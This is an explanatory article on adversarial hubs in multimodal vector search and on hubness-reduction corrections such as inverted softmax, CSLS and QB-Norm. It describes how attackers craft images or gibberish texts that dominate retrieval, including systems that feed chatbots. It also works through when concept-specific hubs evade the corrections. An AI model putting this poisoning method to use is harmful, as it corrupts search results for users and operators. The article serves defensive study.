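# Hubness reduction as a defense against adversarial hubs in vector search

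## How a few items come to dominate vector search, and how an attacker makes one

Vector search finds stored images, texts or sounds by meaning instead of by matching words. Photo libraries and online shops use it, as do many chatbots that look up documents before they answer. Researchers have long known that a few stored items, called hubs, turn up in far more result lists than they should. They have devised a range of corrections, known as hubness reduction, to lower the rankings of these items. They developed the corrections when hubs arose by accident from the geometry of the data. Attackers can now make hubs on purpose, and whether the old corrections stop them depends largely on how closely a crafted hub resembles an accidental one.

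### From a query to a ranked list

A vector search system starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns an input into an embedding. The embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Training adjusts the encoder until related inputs get arrows that point in similar directions. The operator runs the encoder over the whole collection, the gallery, and stores the results. When a query arrives, the system encodes it too and compares it with every gallery item, usually by cosine similarity:

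cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system then sorts the gallery by this score and returns the k highest-scoring items, called the top-k results.

Some encoders place different kinds of input in one shared space. OpenAI's CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on captioned pictures, so that a photograph and its caption land near each other. A user can then type a sentence and get back photographs. Meta's ImageBind extends the idea to sound and other kinds of data. Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2026) point out in *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* that searching for images with text removes a safeguard, because a text and an image can be compared only through their embeddings, whereas two texts can also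 be compared word by word.

### Why some items are near everything

An item's k-occurrence is the number of top-k lists it appears in, counted over the other items in the collection or over a set of queries. If each of n items is used once as the query, there are n lists with k places each, so the average k-occurrence is exactly k. A natural hub is an item whose k-occurrence is far above that average even though nobody has tampered with it. Its extra places leave fewer for other items. At the other extreme are antihubs, which *GICDM* (2026) defines as points that appear in no other point's list.

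In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) give the standard account of how hubs arise. They generated 10,000 random points, drawing each coordinate independently from a normal distribution, and counted how often each point was among the five nearest neighbors of the others. They measured how uneven the counts were by their skewness, which is zero for a symmetric distribution and grows as a few points get much higher counts than the rest. The skewness was 0.118 in 3 dimensions, 2.055 in 20 and 19.210 in 100. In high dimensions, the points with the highest counts tended to be near the center of the data. The rank correlation between a point's count and its distance from the mean went from −0.05 in 3 dimensions to −0.87 in 100.

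A point nearer the mean of the data is, on average, nearer to a random query. Suppose each point has 100 coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A point's squared distance from the center is then about 100, so almost all points lie in a thin shell about 10 units out, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. By chance, a few lie slightly further in. The expected squared distance from a fixed point z to a random point is ‖z‖² + 100, because the cross term averages out to zero. This is 200 for a z at the typical distance of 10, and 174 for a z two standard deviations closer in, at about 8.6. *A Fast and Easy Regression Technique for k-NN Classification* (2018) makes the same argument for any pair of points.

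In plain distance, the difference is only 13.2 against 14.1, but it matters because a nearest-neighbor list includes only the closest points. A top-5 list drawn from 10,000 points includes the closest 0.05 percent, and a modest shift of the whole distance distribution multiplies a point's odds of falling in so thin a tail. By a rough normal-curve estimate, the inner point appears in about 40 lists and the typical point in one or two. Radovanović and colleagues proved that for normal data, the gap in average distance between two such points keeps growing with the number of dimensions beyond some minimum, so hubs of this sort result from the distribution itself rather than chance variation in one sample.

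In the same study, across 50 real data sets, skewness rose with the number of dimensions (a correlation of 0.62) and more closely with the number of dimensions in which the data actually vary (0.80). Real data also form clusters, and hubs usually sit near the center of their own cluster rather than the center of the whole data set. A collection can therefore have as many places for a hub as it has subjects, which helps attackers.

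Cosine similarity nearly eliminates hubness when data is spread evenly around the origin. It depends only on the directions of points, and when no direction is favored, no point is more central than another. *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023) reports that scaling high-dimensional normal data to unit length cut the skewness from 11.62 to 0.37.

*Mind the Gap* (2022) found that neural encoders squeeze their embeddings into a narrow cone, even before training. An item whose embedding points along the middle of the cone is close to every other item in it.

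### Building a hub on purpose

If hubs lie near the center, an attacker can make one by placing an item there. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, first posted in December 2024 and since revised) showed how to do this with an ordinary image. The attacker must be able to add one item to the gallery, for instance by uploading a picture. In the basic version, the attacker also has a copy of the encoder and a sample of typical queries.

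The attacker first encodes the sample, which is 100 captions in the main experiments, and averages the embeddings. The attacker then takes any picture and repeatedly makes small changes to its pixels that move its embedding toward that average. By default, no color value may end up more than 16 steps from its original value on a scale of 255. The finished image looks much like the original to a person, but the encoder places it among the queries.

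The average is the right target for a simple reason. Let q₁, …, qₘ be the query embeddings, scaled to length 1, and let c be their mean. For any candidate embedding v, also of length 1, the average similarity to the queries is

(1/m) Σ v · qᵢ = v · c

and this is largest when v points in the same direction as c. The best achievable value is the length of c. For a large set of queries, that length is close to the square root of the average similarity between pairs of queries, so the more alike the queries are, the higher a single item can score against all of them. In ImageBind, Zhang and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.219 between texts, which would put the ceiling at about 0.47. The value they measured for the center of the queries was 0.454.

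A small sample of queries is enough because averaging largely cancels out the peculiarities of individual captions. Using more than about 100 queries improved the attack only slightly.

An adversarial hub aimed at every query, whatever its subject, is called a universal hub. An attacker can also make a concept-specific hub by averaging only the queries about one subject, such as a type of product, and steering the image toward their average. This hub should appear whenever someone searches for that subject but not otherwise, which suits a spammer selling a particular product and makes the hub harder to notice.

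### What one image does to a search engine

Two measures of the damage are R@k and median rank. For a hub, R@k is the share of queries that return it in their top k results. For relevant items, R@k is the share of those items that the search returns in the top k. An item's median rank is the middle value of its positions across all queries, so a hub with a median rank of 1 comes first for at least half of them.

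Zhang and colleagues ran their main test on MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions written by people. They used the 25,000 test captions as queries to search about 5,000 images. If the top places were shared equally, each image would come first for five captions. With ImageBind as the encoder, the strongest natural hub came first for 102. A single adversarial hub made from 100 captions came first for about 21,000, roughly 207 times as many. Over 100 repetitions, the adversarial hub came first for an average of 85.1 percent of captions (R@1) and was in the top ten for 99.0 percent (R@10).

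The similarities explain the size of that gap. In ImageBind, a random image and a text have an average similarity of only 0.014, so nearly the whole gallery is almost at right angles to any given caption. The photograph a caption describes scores 0.311 on average, while the hub averages 0.392 against captions unrelated to it. The hub can outrank a correct match without resembling any particular caption because even correct matches have rather low similarity. Some correct matches do beat the hub, which is why about 15 percent of captions still get another image first.

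The harm to ordinary results depends on how far down the list anyone looks. The share of captions whose correct image came first fell from 48.4 to 10.9 percent. The share whose correct image made the top ten fell only from 81.0 to 79.8 percent, because the attacker's image pushes each of the others down by at most one place. Someone scrolling through a page of photographs sees one odd picture at the top, but a program that uses only the first result gets the attacker's image most of the time.

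The concept-specific attack used two kinds of hubs. Word-based hubs target all captions that contain a given word from a list of 100 visual words. Cluster-based hubs target one of 1,000 groups of captions, which an algorithm sorted by their embeddings.

| Hub (ImageBind, MS COCO, no defense) | R@1, targeted queries | R@10, targeted queries | R@1, unrelated queries | R@10, unrelated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
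| Universal | 85.1% | 99.0% | – | – |
| Word-based | 28.6% | 61.7% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Cluster-based | 100% | 100% | 8.6% | 18.4% |

The contrast between the last two rows follows from the ceiling described above. Captions that share a word can describe quite different scenes, so their average is a poor match for each of them. Clustering groups similar captions, so an item at a cluster's center outranks every other item for them. The perfect score deserves some caution, because each of the 1,000 clusters holds only 25 captions on average and the attacker knew the targeted captions exactly. When the attacker's queries came instead from a different data set of video captions, the cluster-based hubs still reached an R@1 of 91.1 percent on the matching MS COCO captions, so most of the effect remains without that knowledge.

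Universal hubs lose more of their effectiveness when the attacker knows little about the queries. Hubs built from the same video captions ranked first for 35.8 percent of MS COCO captions, but those built from descriptions of birds ranked first for only 4.8 percent.

An attacker who doesn't know the encoder can also do worse, depending on which encoder the system uses. Hubs made on a set of other models ranked first for 76.9 percent of queries in ImageBind, whose image encoder derives from one of those models, but for well under 1 percent in two encoders of different design. Hiding the encoder protects a system less than the low figures suggest, because deployed systems use a fairly small pool of encoders and an attacker can often guess the right one.

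### Why searching images with images is harder to disrupt

The same attack is much less effective when the query is an image. On a collection of bird photographs, an adversarial hub in ImageBind came first for only 5.5 percent of queries. In the weakest case, with a version of CLIP, the hub came first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the separation of inputs by type in shared spaces. *Mind the Gap* had already shown this separation, known as the modality gap, in CLIP, where images and texts occupy two different regions. Researchers still disagree about the gap's origin, though the attack works regardless. According to *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026), some trace the gap to random initialization, while others have found experimentally that initialization is not responsible.

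In ImageBind, two random images have an average similarity of 0.292, against 0.014 for an image and a text. Because of this gap, honest images score low when the query is a caption, and a hub that crosses the gap has little competition. Honest images score higher when the query is a photograph, and if it shows a bird, other pictures of the same bird score higher still. A score that would easily win for a caption is therefore unremarkable for a photograph.

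The protection is still weak. The bird hub that came first for 5.5 percent of queries was in the top ten for 87.7 percent. The same study included an attack on an image search application published by Pinecone, a vector database company, without access to the application's encoder. The hub in that attack came first for 7.5 percent of queries and reached the top five for 31.7 percent.

Deguchi and colleagues crossed the gap in the other direction by searching for a text that would match any image. They averaged image embeddings, used a second model to turn the average into words, and then replaced the words one at a time with whatever raised the score. For one version of CLIP, this took about three and a half hours on eight graphics processors and produced a meaningless string of 23 tokens (words or fragments of words). During the search, the string's embedding left the region of the texts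 and moved toward the center of the images.

Adding one such text to the collection cut the share of MS COCO images whose top-ranked caption was correct by as much as 29.3 percentage points, from 70.4 to 41.1 percent, in one of the strongest encoders tested. In the version of CLIP that was also tested with a control, the share fell from 50.5 to 44.2 percent, and adding a randomly chosen caption instead changed nothing. The adversarial text is gibberish, which makes it easier to spot than a photograph with slightly altered pixels, and according to the paper a language model could detect it.

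## How the corrections rescale similarity scores

The standard corrections don't change the encoder or its embeddings. They change only the last step of a search, where the system sorts the gallery by similarity. They estimate how close each item is to queries in general and lower the scores of items that are close to too many. Most of the formulas come from research on word translation and music recommendation, and researchers later applied them to image and video search.

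### Inverted softmax

One of these formulas was first developed to correct errors in automatic dictionaries. In *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*, Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) took separate sets of embeddings for English and Italian words and rotated them into a shared space, using 5,000 known translations as a guide. The translation of any other English word should then be the Italian word nearest to it. However, some Italian words were hubs and were given as the translation of many unrelated English words.

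The fix alters the softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. Let s(q, g) be the similarity between a query q and a gallery item g. The ordinary softmax raises e to the power β · s(q, g) and divides this by the sum of the same exponentials over the whole gallery. It can't demote a hub, because every item has the same denominator for a given query, so their order doesn't change.

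The inverted softmax sums over queries instead. With a bank of N queries b₁, …, b_N, the score is

IS(q, g) = exp(β · s(q, g)) / Σᵢ exp(β · s(bᵢ, g))

Each item now has its own denominator, which is large if the item is close to many bank queries. Smith and colleagues describe the change as a reversal of the question. The ordinary softmax estimates whether the English word translates into the Italian candidate, while the inverted one estimates whether the candidate translates back into the English word. A hub translates back into hundreds of words, so each of them gets only a small share. (Their full formula includes one more factor, which is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the order.)

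The inverse temperature β controls how much the closest bank queries dominate the sum. At β = 20, a bank query with a similarity of 0.31 adds about 370 times as much to the denominator as one with a similarity of 0.014. When β is close to zero, all bank queries count nearly equally. Smith and colleagues chose the β that gave the known translations the highest probability. The full sum runs over all 200,000 source words, but they used a random sample of 1,500 to save time.

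A search engine can do most of the computation in advance. The operator encodes the bank queries, compares every gallery item with all of them and stores one sum per item. When a user's query arrives, the system computes the similarities as usual, exponentiates them, divides each by the item's stored sum and sorts the results. The operator has to compare each newly uploaded item with the bank before the correction can apply to it.

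### CSLS

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, worked on the same translation problem but wanted to do without a dictionary. They had two complaints about the inverted softmax. It treats the two languages differently, and someone has to tune β, which is hard when there are no known translations to tune it on. Their alternative, cross-domain similarity local scaling, is

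CSLS(q, g) = 2 · s(q, g) − r(q) − r(g)

Here r(q) is the query's average similarity to its K nearest gallery items, and r(g) is the item's average similarity to its K nearest queries. An item in a crowded region has a high r(g), so the correction lowers its scores relative to those of isolated items. Conneau and colleagues used K = 10 and got essentially the same translation accuracy with 5 and 50.

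The CSLS formula is symmetric because its creators built their dictionary only from pairs of words that were each other's nearest neighbors under CSLS. A search engine ranks in one direction only, and for a single query r(q) is the same for every item, so it can't change the ranking. *Improving Word Translation via Two-Stage Contrastive Learning* (2022) points out that it can be left out. Dividing the remaining terms by 2 gives s(q, g) − r(g)/2, the score by which CSLS sorts the gallery.

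### Querybank normalization

In *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021), Bogolin, Croitoru and colleagues brought these methods together for systems that use text to search for videos, images or sounds. Earlier work had already applied the inverted softmax to image and video search, but it summed over the complete set of test queries. A real search engine receives queries one at a time, so it doesn't have the complete set. Bogolin and colleagues instead filled the bank with captions from the training data, which worked about as well.

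In the QB-Norm framework, the operator first builds a query bank and records the similarity of every gallery item to every bank query. A normalization function then uses these records to rescale the scores of each new query. The inverted softmax and CSLS can both serve as this function.

Both can make search results worse if the bank is a poor match for the gallery. In one experiment, Bogolin and colleagues filled the bank with descriptions of movie scenes and searched a gallery of general web videos. The descriptions retrieved only a small part of the gallery, so they were of little use for finding its hubs, and search results were worse than with no correction.

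The dynamic inverted softmax, which is QB-Norm's default, limits this damage by acting only on some queries. It works as follows:

1. In advance, the operator runs every bank query through the ordinary search and collects the top k results of each. Together these items form the activation set.
2. When a user's query arrives, the system ranks the gallery by ordinary similarity and looks at the first result.
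3. If that result is in the activation set, the system rescores the whole gallery with the inverted softmax. Otherwise it returns the ordinary ranking.

Bogolin and colleagues set k to 1, so the activation set contains every item that ranks first for at least one bank query. They found that β = 20 worked best on their validation data and used it in nearly all their experiments.

Under this rule, a single bank query is enough to put an item in the activation set, so a benign photograph can easily qualify if its own caption is in the bank. The rule also checks only the first result. If a benign item outside the activation set ranks first and a hub ranks second, the correction stays off and the hub remains second.

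### Two later variants

Wang, Jian and Xue (2023), in *Balance Act*, added a second bank, made of gallery-type items such as images. They argue that an item near the center of its own kind of data tends to be close to the other kind as well, so both banks carry evidence about hubs. Their dual inverted softmax computes one inverted softmax with each bank and multiplies the two:

DualIS(q, g) = [exp(β₁ · s(q, g)) / Σⱼ exp(β₁ · s(hⱼ, g))] × [exp(β₂ · s(q, g)) / Σᵢ exp(β₂ · s(bᵢ, g))]

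The hⱼ are the items in the gallery bank. If β₁ is 0, the first factor is the same for every item and the formula reduces to the ordinary inverted softmax. A dynamic version has a separate activation set for each bank. If a bank's set doesn't contain the top result, this version uses the raw similarity in place of that bank's factor.

The argument for a gallery bank is weaker when the hub is artificial. Because of the modality gap, an attacker who moves an image close to the captions may also move it away from other images. If so, the crafted image would appear less popular than an ordinary image when measured against the gallery bank, and the correction would penalize it less.

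*Nearest Neighbor Normalization Improves Multimodal Retrieval* (Chowdhury, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simplified the calculation. The method takes an item's average similarity to its k nearest bank queries, multiplies it by a constant α and subtracts the result from the item's similarity to the user's query. When α is ½, the ranking matches that of CSLS with the same bank and K = k. In the paper's tests, the best α was usually about 0.75 when the bank resembled the test queries, but weaker settings of 0.25 to 0.5 worked better when the bank came from a different data set.

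The simplification makes the method fast because an index can find an item's nearest bank queries without comparing the item with the entire bank. Chowdhury and colleagues also append the penalty to the item's embedding as an extra coordinate and put −1 in the same position in the query's embedding. The dot product of the extended embeddings is then the similarity minus the penalty, so an ordinary vector index can apply the correction without new sorting code.

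### The common form

These formulas are more alike than they look. Taking the logarithm of the inverted softmax and dividing by β doesn't change the order of the items, and it gives

s(q, g) − (1/β) · log Σᵢ exp(β · s(bᵢ, g))

The inverted softmax, CSLS and nearest neighbor normalization all rank items by similarity minus a popularity penalty and differ only in how they calculate the penalty.

| Correction | Penalty for item g |
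|---|---|
| Inverted softmax | (1/β) · log Σᵢ exp(β · s(bᵢ, g)) |
| CSLS | ½ × average similarity to the K nearest bank queries |
| Nearest neighbor normalization | α × average similarity to the k nearest bank queries |

The dual inverted softmax has the same form, but its penalty combines the two banks. The dynamic inverted softmax also subtracts this kind of penalty whenever it is active.

In each case the penalty depends on the item and the bank, not on the user's query. A hub outranks a genuine match if its lead in similarity is larger than the difference between their penalties. An item that is popular only among queries missing from the bank gets the same penalty as an item that nobody searches for.

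The parameters β and K determine how strongly the penalty reflects popularity concentrated among a few queries. The inverted softmax penalty approaches the item's highest similarity to any bank query when β is very large, and its average similarity over the whole bank, plus a constant, when β is very small. K has a similar effect in CSLS, where K = 1 uses only the closest bank query and K = N averages over all of them. Averaging over the whole bank barely penalizes an item that is popular only within one small subject. Using only the closest query penalizes that item heavily, along with every honest item that happens to match a bank query well.

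### Mutual proximity

Mutual proximity is older and works with ranks instead of similarities. In *Local and Global Scaling Reduce Hubs in Space* (2012), Schnitzer, Flexer and colleagues developed it for music recommendation, where certain songs kept turning up as similar to nearly everything. They started by noticing that a hub can be the nearest neighbor of a thousand songs, but only a few songs can be the hub's nearest neighbors. Most of the hub's neighbor relationships therefore run in one direction, and a score that requires closeness in both directions will remove them.

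For two objects x and y in a collection of n objects, with distances d, the definition is

MP(x, y) = |{j : d(x, j) > d(x, y)} ∩ {j : d(y, j) > d(y, x)}| / n

MP counts the objects that are farther from x than y is and also farther from y than x is, then divides by n. The result is close to 1 only if x and y are each among the other's nearest neighbors. If y is a hub, many other objects are closer to it than x is, so the count drops. *Defending a Music Recommender Against Hubness-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) uses 1 − MP as a distance, so that close pairs have small values.

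The exact count requires the distance between every pair of objects, which takes a lot of computation in a large collection. Schnitzer and colleagues offer two shortcuts. The first treats the two conditions as independent and multiplies their probabilities. The second fits a normal curve to each object's distances, using a small random sample of the collection. About 30 objects are enough if the distances follow a normal curve, and the amount of computation then grows in proportion to the size of the collection instead of its square.

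*GICDM* classifies the normal-curve version as global because it uses all of an object's distances, and CSLS as local because it uses only near neighbors. NICDM, another local method, came from image search. It divides the distance between two objects by √(μₓ · μᵧ), where μ is an object's average distance to its nearest neighbors. For a fixed query x, taking logarithms and dropping the constant μₓ term leaves log d(x, y) − ½ log μᵧ. As in CSLS, the adjustment depends only on the item and has a factor of ½.

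Mutual proximity doesn't reduce to a fixed penalty, because the count depends on where the particular query falls in the item's own list. Globally corrected retrieval, a related method that Bogolin and colleagues also fit into their framework, relies even more on that position. It sorts items mainly by the rank of the user's query among the bank queries closest to each item, and uses similarity only to break ties.

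### A worked example

The following example is constructed. Its similarities are rounded from those that Zhang and colleagues measured in ImageBind, except for the figure for the concept-specific hub, which is an assumption. The bank holds 1,000 queries and β is 20. A user enters a query that isn't in the bank, and three images are in competition:

- The true match has a similarity of 0.31 to the user's query and the background value of 0.014 to every bank query.
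- A universal hub has a similarity of 0.39 to the user's query and to every bank query.
- A concept-specific hub has a similarity of 0.45 to the user's query and to m bank queries on the same subject, and 0.014 to the rest.

Without a correction, either hub would beat the true match.

Under the inverted softmax, the true match's numerator is exp(20 × 0.31) = exp(6.2), or about 493. Its denominator is 1,000 × exp(0.28), or about 1,323, so it scores 0.37. The universal hub's numerator is exp(7.8) and its denominator is 1,000 times that, so it scores exactly 0.001. An irrelevant image with a similarity of 0.014 to everything gets the same score, so the hub no longer ranks above such images.

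The concept-specific hub has a numerator of exp(9), or about 8,103. Its denominator is m × 8,103 + (1,000 − m) × 1.323. If m is 1, the denominator is about 9,425 and the hub scores 0.86, more than twice the true match's score. The hub still scores higher than the true match when m is 2, at 0.46, and falls below it only when m reaches 3, at 0.32.

| Image | Similarity to the user's query | Inverted softmax | CSLS, leaving out r(q) | Share of the bank farther from the image than the user's query |
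|---|---|---|---|---|
| True match | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.606 | 1.000 |
| Universal hub | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.390 | 0 |
| Concept-specific hub, m = 0 | 0.45 | 6.12 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Concept-specific hub, m = 1 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.842 | 0.999 |
| Concept-specific hub, m = 2 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.799 | 0.998 |
| Concept-specific hub, m = 3 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.755 | 0.997 |
| Concept-specific hub, m = 7 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.581 | 0.993 |

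(Inverted softmax scores can exceed 1 here because the user's query isn't part of the sum in the denominator.)

The concept-specific hub leads the true match by 0.14 in similarity, so in the logarithmic form it loses only if its penalty is at least 0.14 larger. The difference in penalties is 0.098 with one bank query on the subject, 0.129 with two and 0.148 with three, so the hub loses once the bank has three such queries.

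CSLS with K = 10 needs more bank queries on the subject to push the hub below the true match. The true match scores 2 × 0.31 − 0.014 = 0.606. The hub scores 0.90 minus its average similarity to its ten nearest bank queries, and each of the m queries on the subject raises that average by only 0.0436. The hub still scores higher when m is 6, with 0.624, but scores lower when m is 7. The choice of K matters much more here than in Conneau and colleagues' translations, where it made almost no difference. The hub falls below the true match from m = 4 if K is 5, but only from m = 33 if K is 50.

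CSLS also penalizes the universal hub less than the inverted softmax does. It ranks the hub below the true match, but the hub's score of 0.390 is still far above an irrelevant image's 0.014, so the hub comes second. This matters to a defender who cares about the top ten results. Because the CSLS penalty includes a factor of ½, a hub that is equally close to all queries keeps half of its similarity, whereas the inverted softmax cancels its whole advantage.

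Mutual proximity needs some adaptation because it is defined for a single collection, while a search engine compares queries with images. A natural version uses the product form, multiplying the share of gallery images that are farther from the user's query than the candidate image is by the share of bank queries that are farther from the candidate image than the user's query is. The universal hub is equally close to all queries, so no bank query is farther away and its score is 0. If its similarities varied slightly, the user's query would rank at a random place among the bank queries and the hub's score would average about one half, still well below the true match's score.

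Each bank query on the subject lowers the concept-specific hub's score by 0.1 percent, so three lower it by 0.3 percent. This penalty is tiny, but so is the hub's advantage, because ranks don't reflect how far ahead it is. In a gallery of 5,000 images, coming second instead of first reduces the true match's score by only 0.02 percent. With m = 1, the true match therefore scores higher than the hub, 0.9996 to 0.9988. But if just one bank query fits the true match better than the user's query does, the true match drops to 0.9986 and the hub scores higher. Real images have many such near neighbors, so small chance differences in rank would determine which image scores higher.

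QB-Norm's activation set doesn't help against the concept-specific hub in this example. If m is 0, the hub isn't the top result for any bank query, so it stays outside the set. It is the top result for the user's query, so the correction stays off and the hub ranks first on raw similarity. If m is 1 or 2, the hub is in the set and the correction switches on, but the inverted softmax is too weak to demote it.

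### How well the bank has to cover a subject

The example suggests that a correction's success depends mostly on whether the bank contains enough queries about the attacker's subject. All the methods stop the universal hub from coming first, because any sample of queries reveals it. The concept-specific hub is closer to the user's query but looks unpopular, because most queries in the bank are about other subjects. This fits Zhang and colleagues' general finding that corrections for natural hubs fail against hubs aimed at one concept, even when the attacker has not tried to evade the correction.

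In the cluster-based attack, each group contained on average 0.1 percent of the test captions. A random bank of 1,000 such captions would include one caption from a given group on average, but none more than a third of the time. It would include at least three, the number the inverted softmax needs, about 8 percent of the time, and at least seven, the number CSLS needs, almost never.

A larger bank doesn't solve the problem for the inverted softmax. Its denominator sums over the whole bank, so the background grows in proportion to the bank. In the example, the subject has to make up about 0.25 percent of the bank, or one query in 400, whatever the bank's size. A bank of 10,000 queries would need 26 on the subject but would typically contain ten. At β = 20, even a perfectly balanced bank could protect no more than about 400 separate subjects.

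Increasing β relaxes this limit. At β = 30, one query on the subject in a bank of 1,000 is enough to demote the hub. But the stricter penalty also applies to genuine images. If the bank contains one query that matches the true image at 0.31, the image's penalty rises by 0.07, compared with 0.016 at β = 20, and the hub with m = 1 again ranks above the true image.

CSLS benefits from a larger bank because it uses only an item's ten nearest queries and needs seven of them to be on the subject, however many other queries there are. A bank of 10,000 with ten queries on the subject would be enough. But a larger bank also contains more queries that resemble the true match. Once the hub's ten nearest queries are all on its subject, its score cannot fall below 0.45. The true match then ranks below the hub if its average similarity to its own ten nearest bank queries is above 0.17. The inverted softmax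 works better here. If the true match had a similarity of 0.2 to each of the m queries on the subject, the hub would still rank below it for any m of at least 3.

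## What the corrections do to retrieval when nobody is attacking

Most searches involve no attacker, so a correction mainly affects ordinary results. In most published tests it improves them, because natural hubs, like adversarial ones, push correct answers down the list. But the size of the gain depends heavily on the encoder and the query bank, and in some tests the results got worse.

### Early gains in video, image and audio search

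Bogolin and colleagues tested the dynamic inverted softmax in 2021 on models that newer ones have since outperformed. Their main collection was MSR-VTT, about 10,000 web videos with 20 captions each. Without the correction, a video search model called TT-CE+ ranked the correct video first for 14.9 percent of the test captions. The correction raised this share (R@1) to 17.3 percent with a bank of 60,000 training captions, 17.0 percent with only 5,000, and 17.5 percent with a bank made of the test captions themselves.

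Gains elsewhere varied considerably. On ActivityNet, a collection of YouTube videos, R@1 rose from 36.3 to 41.4 percent with CLIP4Clip, which adapts CLIP to video. On six other video collections, the gains ranged from 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. R@1 rose from 30.3 to 34.8 percent for text searches of MS COCO with CLIP, and from 23.1 to 23.9 percent for searches for sounds. Searches of images using images gained least, with increases of 0.4 points for birds and 0.3 for products.

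Two years later, Wang and colleagues reported further gains from adding a gallery bank. On MS COCO with CLIP, the ordinary inverted softmax reached 35.2 percent and the dual version 37.9 percent. On Flickr30k, a collection of 31,000 captioned photographs, both versions lowered CLIP's R@1, from 59.0 percent to 57.8 with the ordinary version and 58.0 with the dual one.

The settings probably explain that loss. Chowdhury and colleagues ran the dual inverted softmax on the same collection, with almost the same starting score and the same share of the training data in the banks, and reached 65.3 percent. They had tuned its two β values on held-out training data, which took about 100 times as much computation as tuning their own nearest neighbor normalization. The two runs of the dual inverted softmax differ by seven points, which is more than most of the differences between formulas.

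### What stronger encoders leave to correct

Chowdhury and colleagues also tested much stronger encoders than the 2021 study did. The table shows their results for text searches of MS COCO, with banks drawn from its training data. Fine-tuning means further training an encoder on the named collection. The changes are in percentage points.

| Encoder | R@1 without correction | Change with dual inverted softmax | Change with nearest neighbor normalization |
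|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 30.4% | +7.4 | +7.1 |
| SigLIP | 47.2% | +2.8 | +3.1 |
| BEiT-3 Large | 49.3% | +2.3 | +2.9 |
| BLIP, fine-tuned on MS COCO | 62.7% | +1.3 | +1.8 |
| BEiT-3 Large, fine-tuned on MS COCO | 63.8% | −0.3 | +0.4 |

The gains shrink as the encoders improve, but fine-tuning seems to matter more than the encoder's overall strength. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on MS COCO starts at 45.9 percent, close to SigLIP, yet nearest neighbor normalization added only 1.5 points, half of SigLIP's gain. BEiT-3 Large fine-tuned on Flickr30k gained 2.5 points on MS COCO and lost 0.2 on Flickr30k.

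A likely reason is that fine-tuning on a collection already removes many of its hubs. With plain CLIP, the most frequently retrieved MS COCO image came up for 162 captions, and nearest neighbor normalization cut this to 48. Chowdhury and colleagues found that the correction evened out retrievals across images about as much as fine-tuning did.

The 0.2-point loss is too small to mean much, since the 95 percent confidence interval for that encoder extends 0.9 points either way. The dual inverted softmax did worse on the same encoder and collection, with a drop from 88.0 to 86.7 percent.

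SigLIP dates from 2023 and BEiT-3 from 2022, so these figures are only a guide to the encoders of 2026. If the pattern holds, the corrections might raise R@1 by about three points for a general encoder used without fine-tuning, and by one or two points at best for an encoder fine-tuned on the collection.

### Sinkhorn normalization and the advantage of knowing the queries

In *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) examine a limitation of the inverted softmax. It gives every gallery item the same total score over the bank but does not equalize the queries' totals. A vague bank query that is close to much of the gallery therefore adds to the penalties of many items.

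Sinkhorn normalization balances both sides. The operator builds a table with one row for each bank query and one column for each gallery item, and fills each cell with exp(β · s). The procedure then has three steps:

1. Rescale every row so that all rows have the same total.
2. Rescale every column so that all columns have the same total, which upsets the rows a little.
3. Repeat both steps, ten times in all, and use each column's final scaling factor to correct that item's scores.

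The result is again similarity minus a penalty, and the penalty is a weighted version of the one in the inverted softmax:

(1/β) · log Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(β · s(bᵢ, g))

The weight wᵢ is small for a bank query that is close to much of the gallery. If all the weights were equal, the ranking would be the same as the inverted softmax ranking. A dual-bank version adds training images to the table as extra columns, which help set the weights but never appear in search results.

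The next table gives R@1 in percent for text searches. X-Pool is a video search model built on CLIP, and DiDeMo is a collection of about 10,000 short personal videos.

| Encoder and collection | No correction | Inverted softmax, test queries | Sinkhorn, test queries | Inverted softmax, training bank | Sinkhorn, training bank | Dual-bank Sinkhorn, training banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 58.8 | 66.8 | 69.3 | 65.1 | 66.3 | 67.1 |
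| Fine-tuned CLIP, Flickr30k | 74.2 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 76.0 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, MS COCO | 47.5 | 50.1 | 51.6 | 48.6 | 49.0 | 49.3 |
| X-Pool, MSR-VTT | 48.0 | 50.8 | 52.7 | 48.9 | 48.1 | 49.2 |
| X-Pool, DiDeMo | 47.3 | 50.9 | 53.1 | 46.5 | 45.9 | 47.8 |

The largest gains come from banks made of the test queries. With banks made of training data, the dual-bank version added 8.3 points to plain CLIP but only 0.5 to 1.8 points to the other four models. Bogolin and colleagues found that a stored bank works almost as well as the test queries, but this does not hold for these stronger models. For fine-tuned CLIP on Flickr30k, the inverted softmax gained 2.4 points with the test queries and 0.7 with training captions.

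The benchmarks' design explains part of this gap. Each test query has one correct item, and each item is the correct answer to about the same number of queries. A system that sees all the queries at once can therefore infer that an item that fits one query very well is probably not the answer to another. Bogolin and colleagues point out that earlier work on image and video search exploited this constraint on purpose.

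Equal totals suit such benchmarks for the same reason. In a real shop or photo library, people want some items far more often than others, so a correction that evens out the totals will also penalize items that are popular on merit, an effect these benchmarks can't measure.

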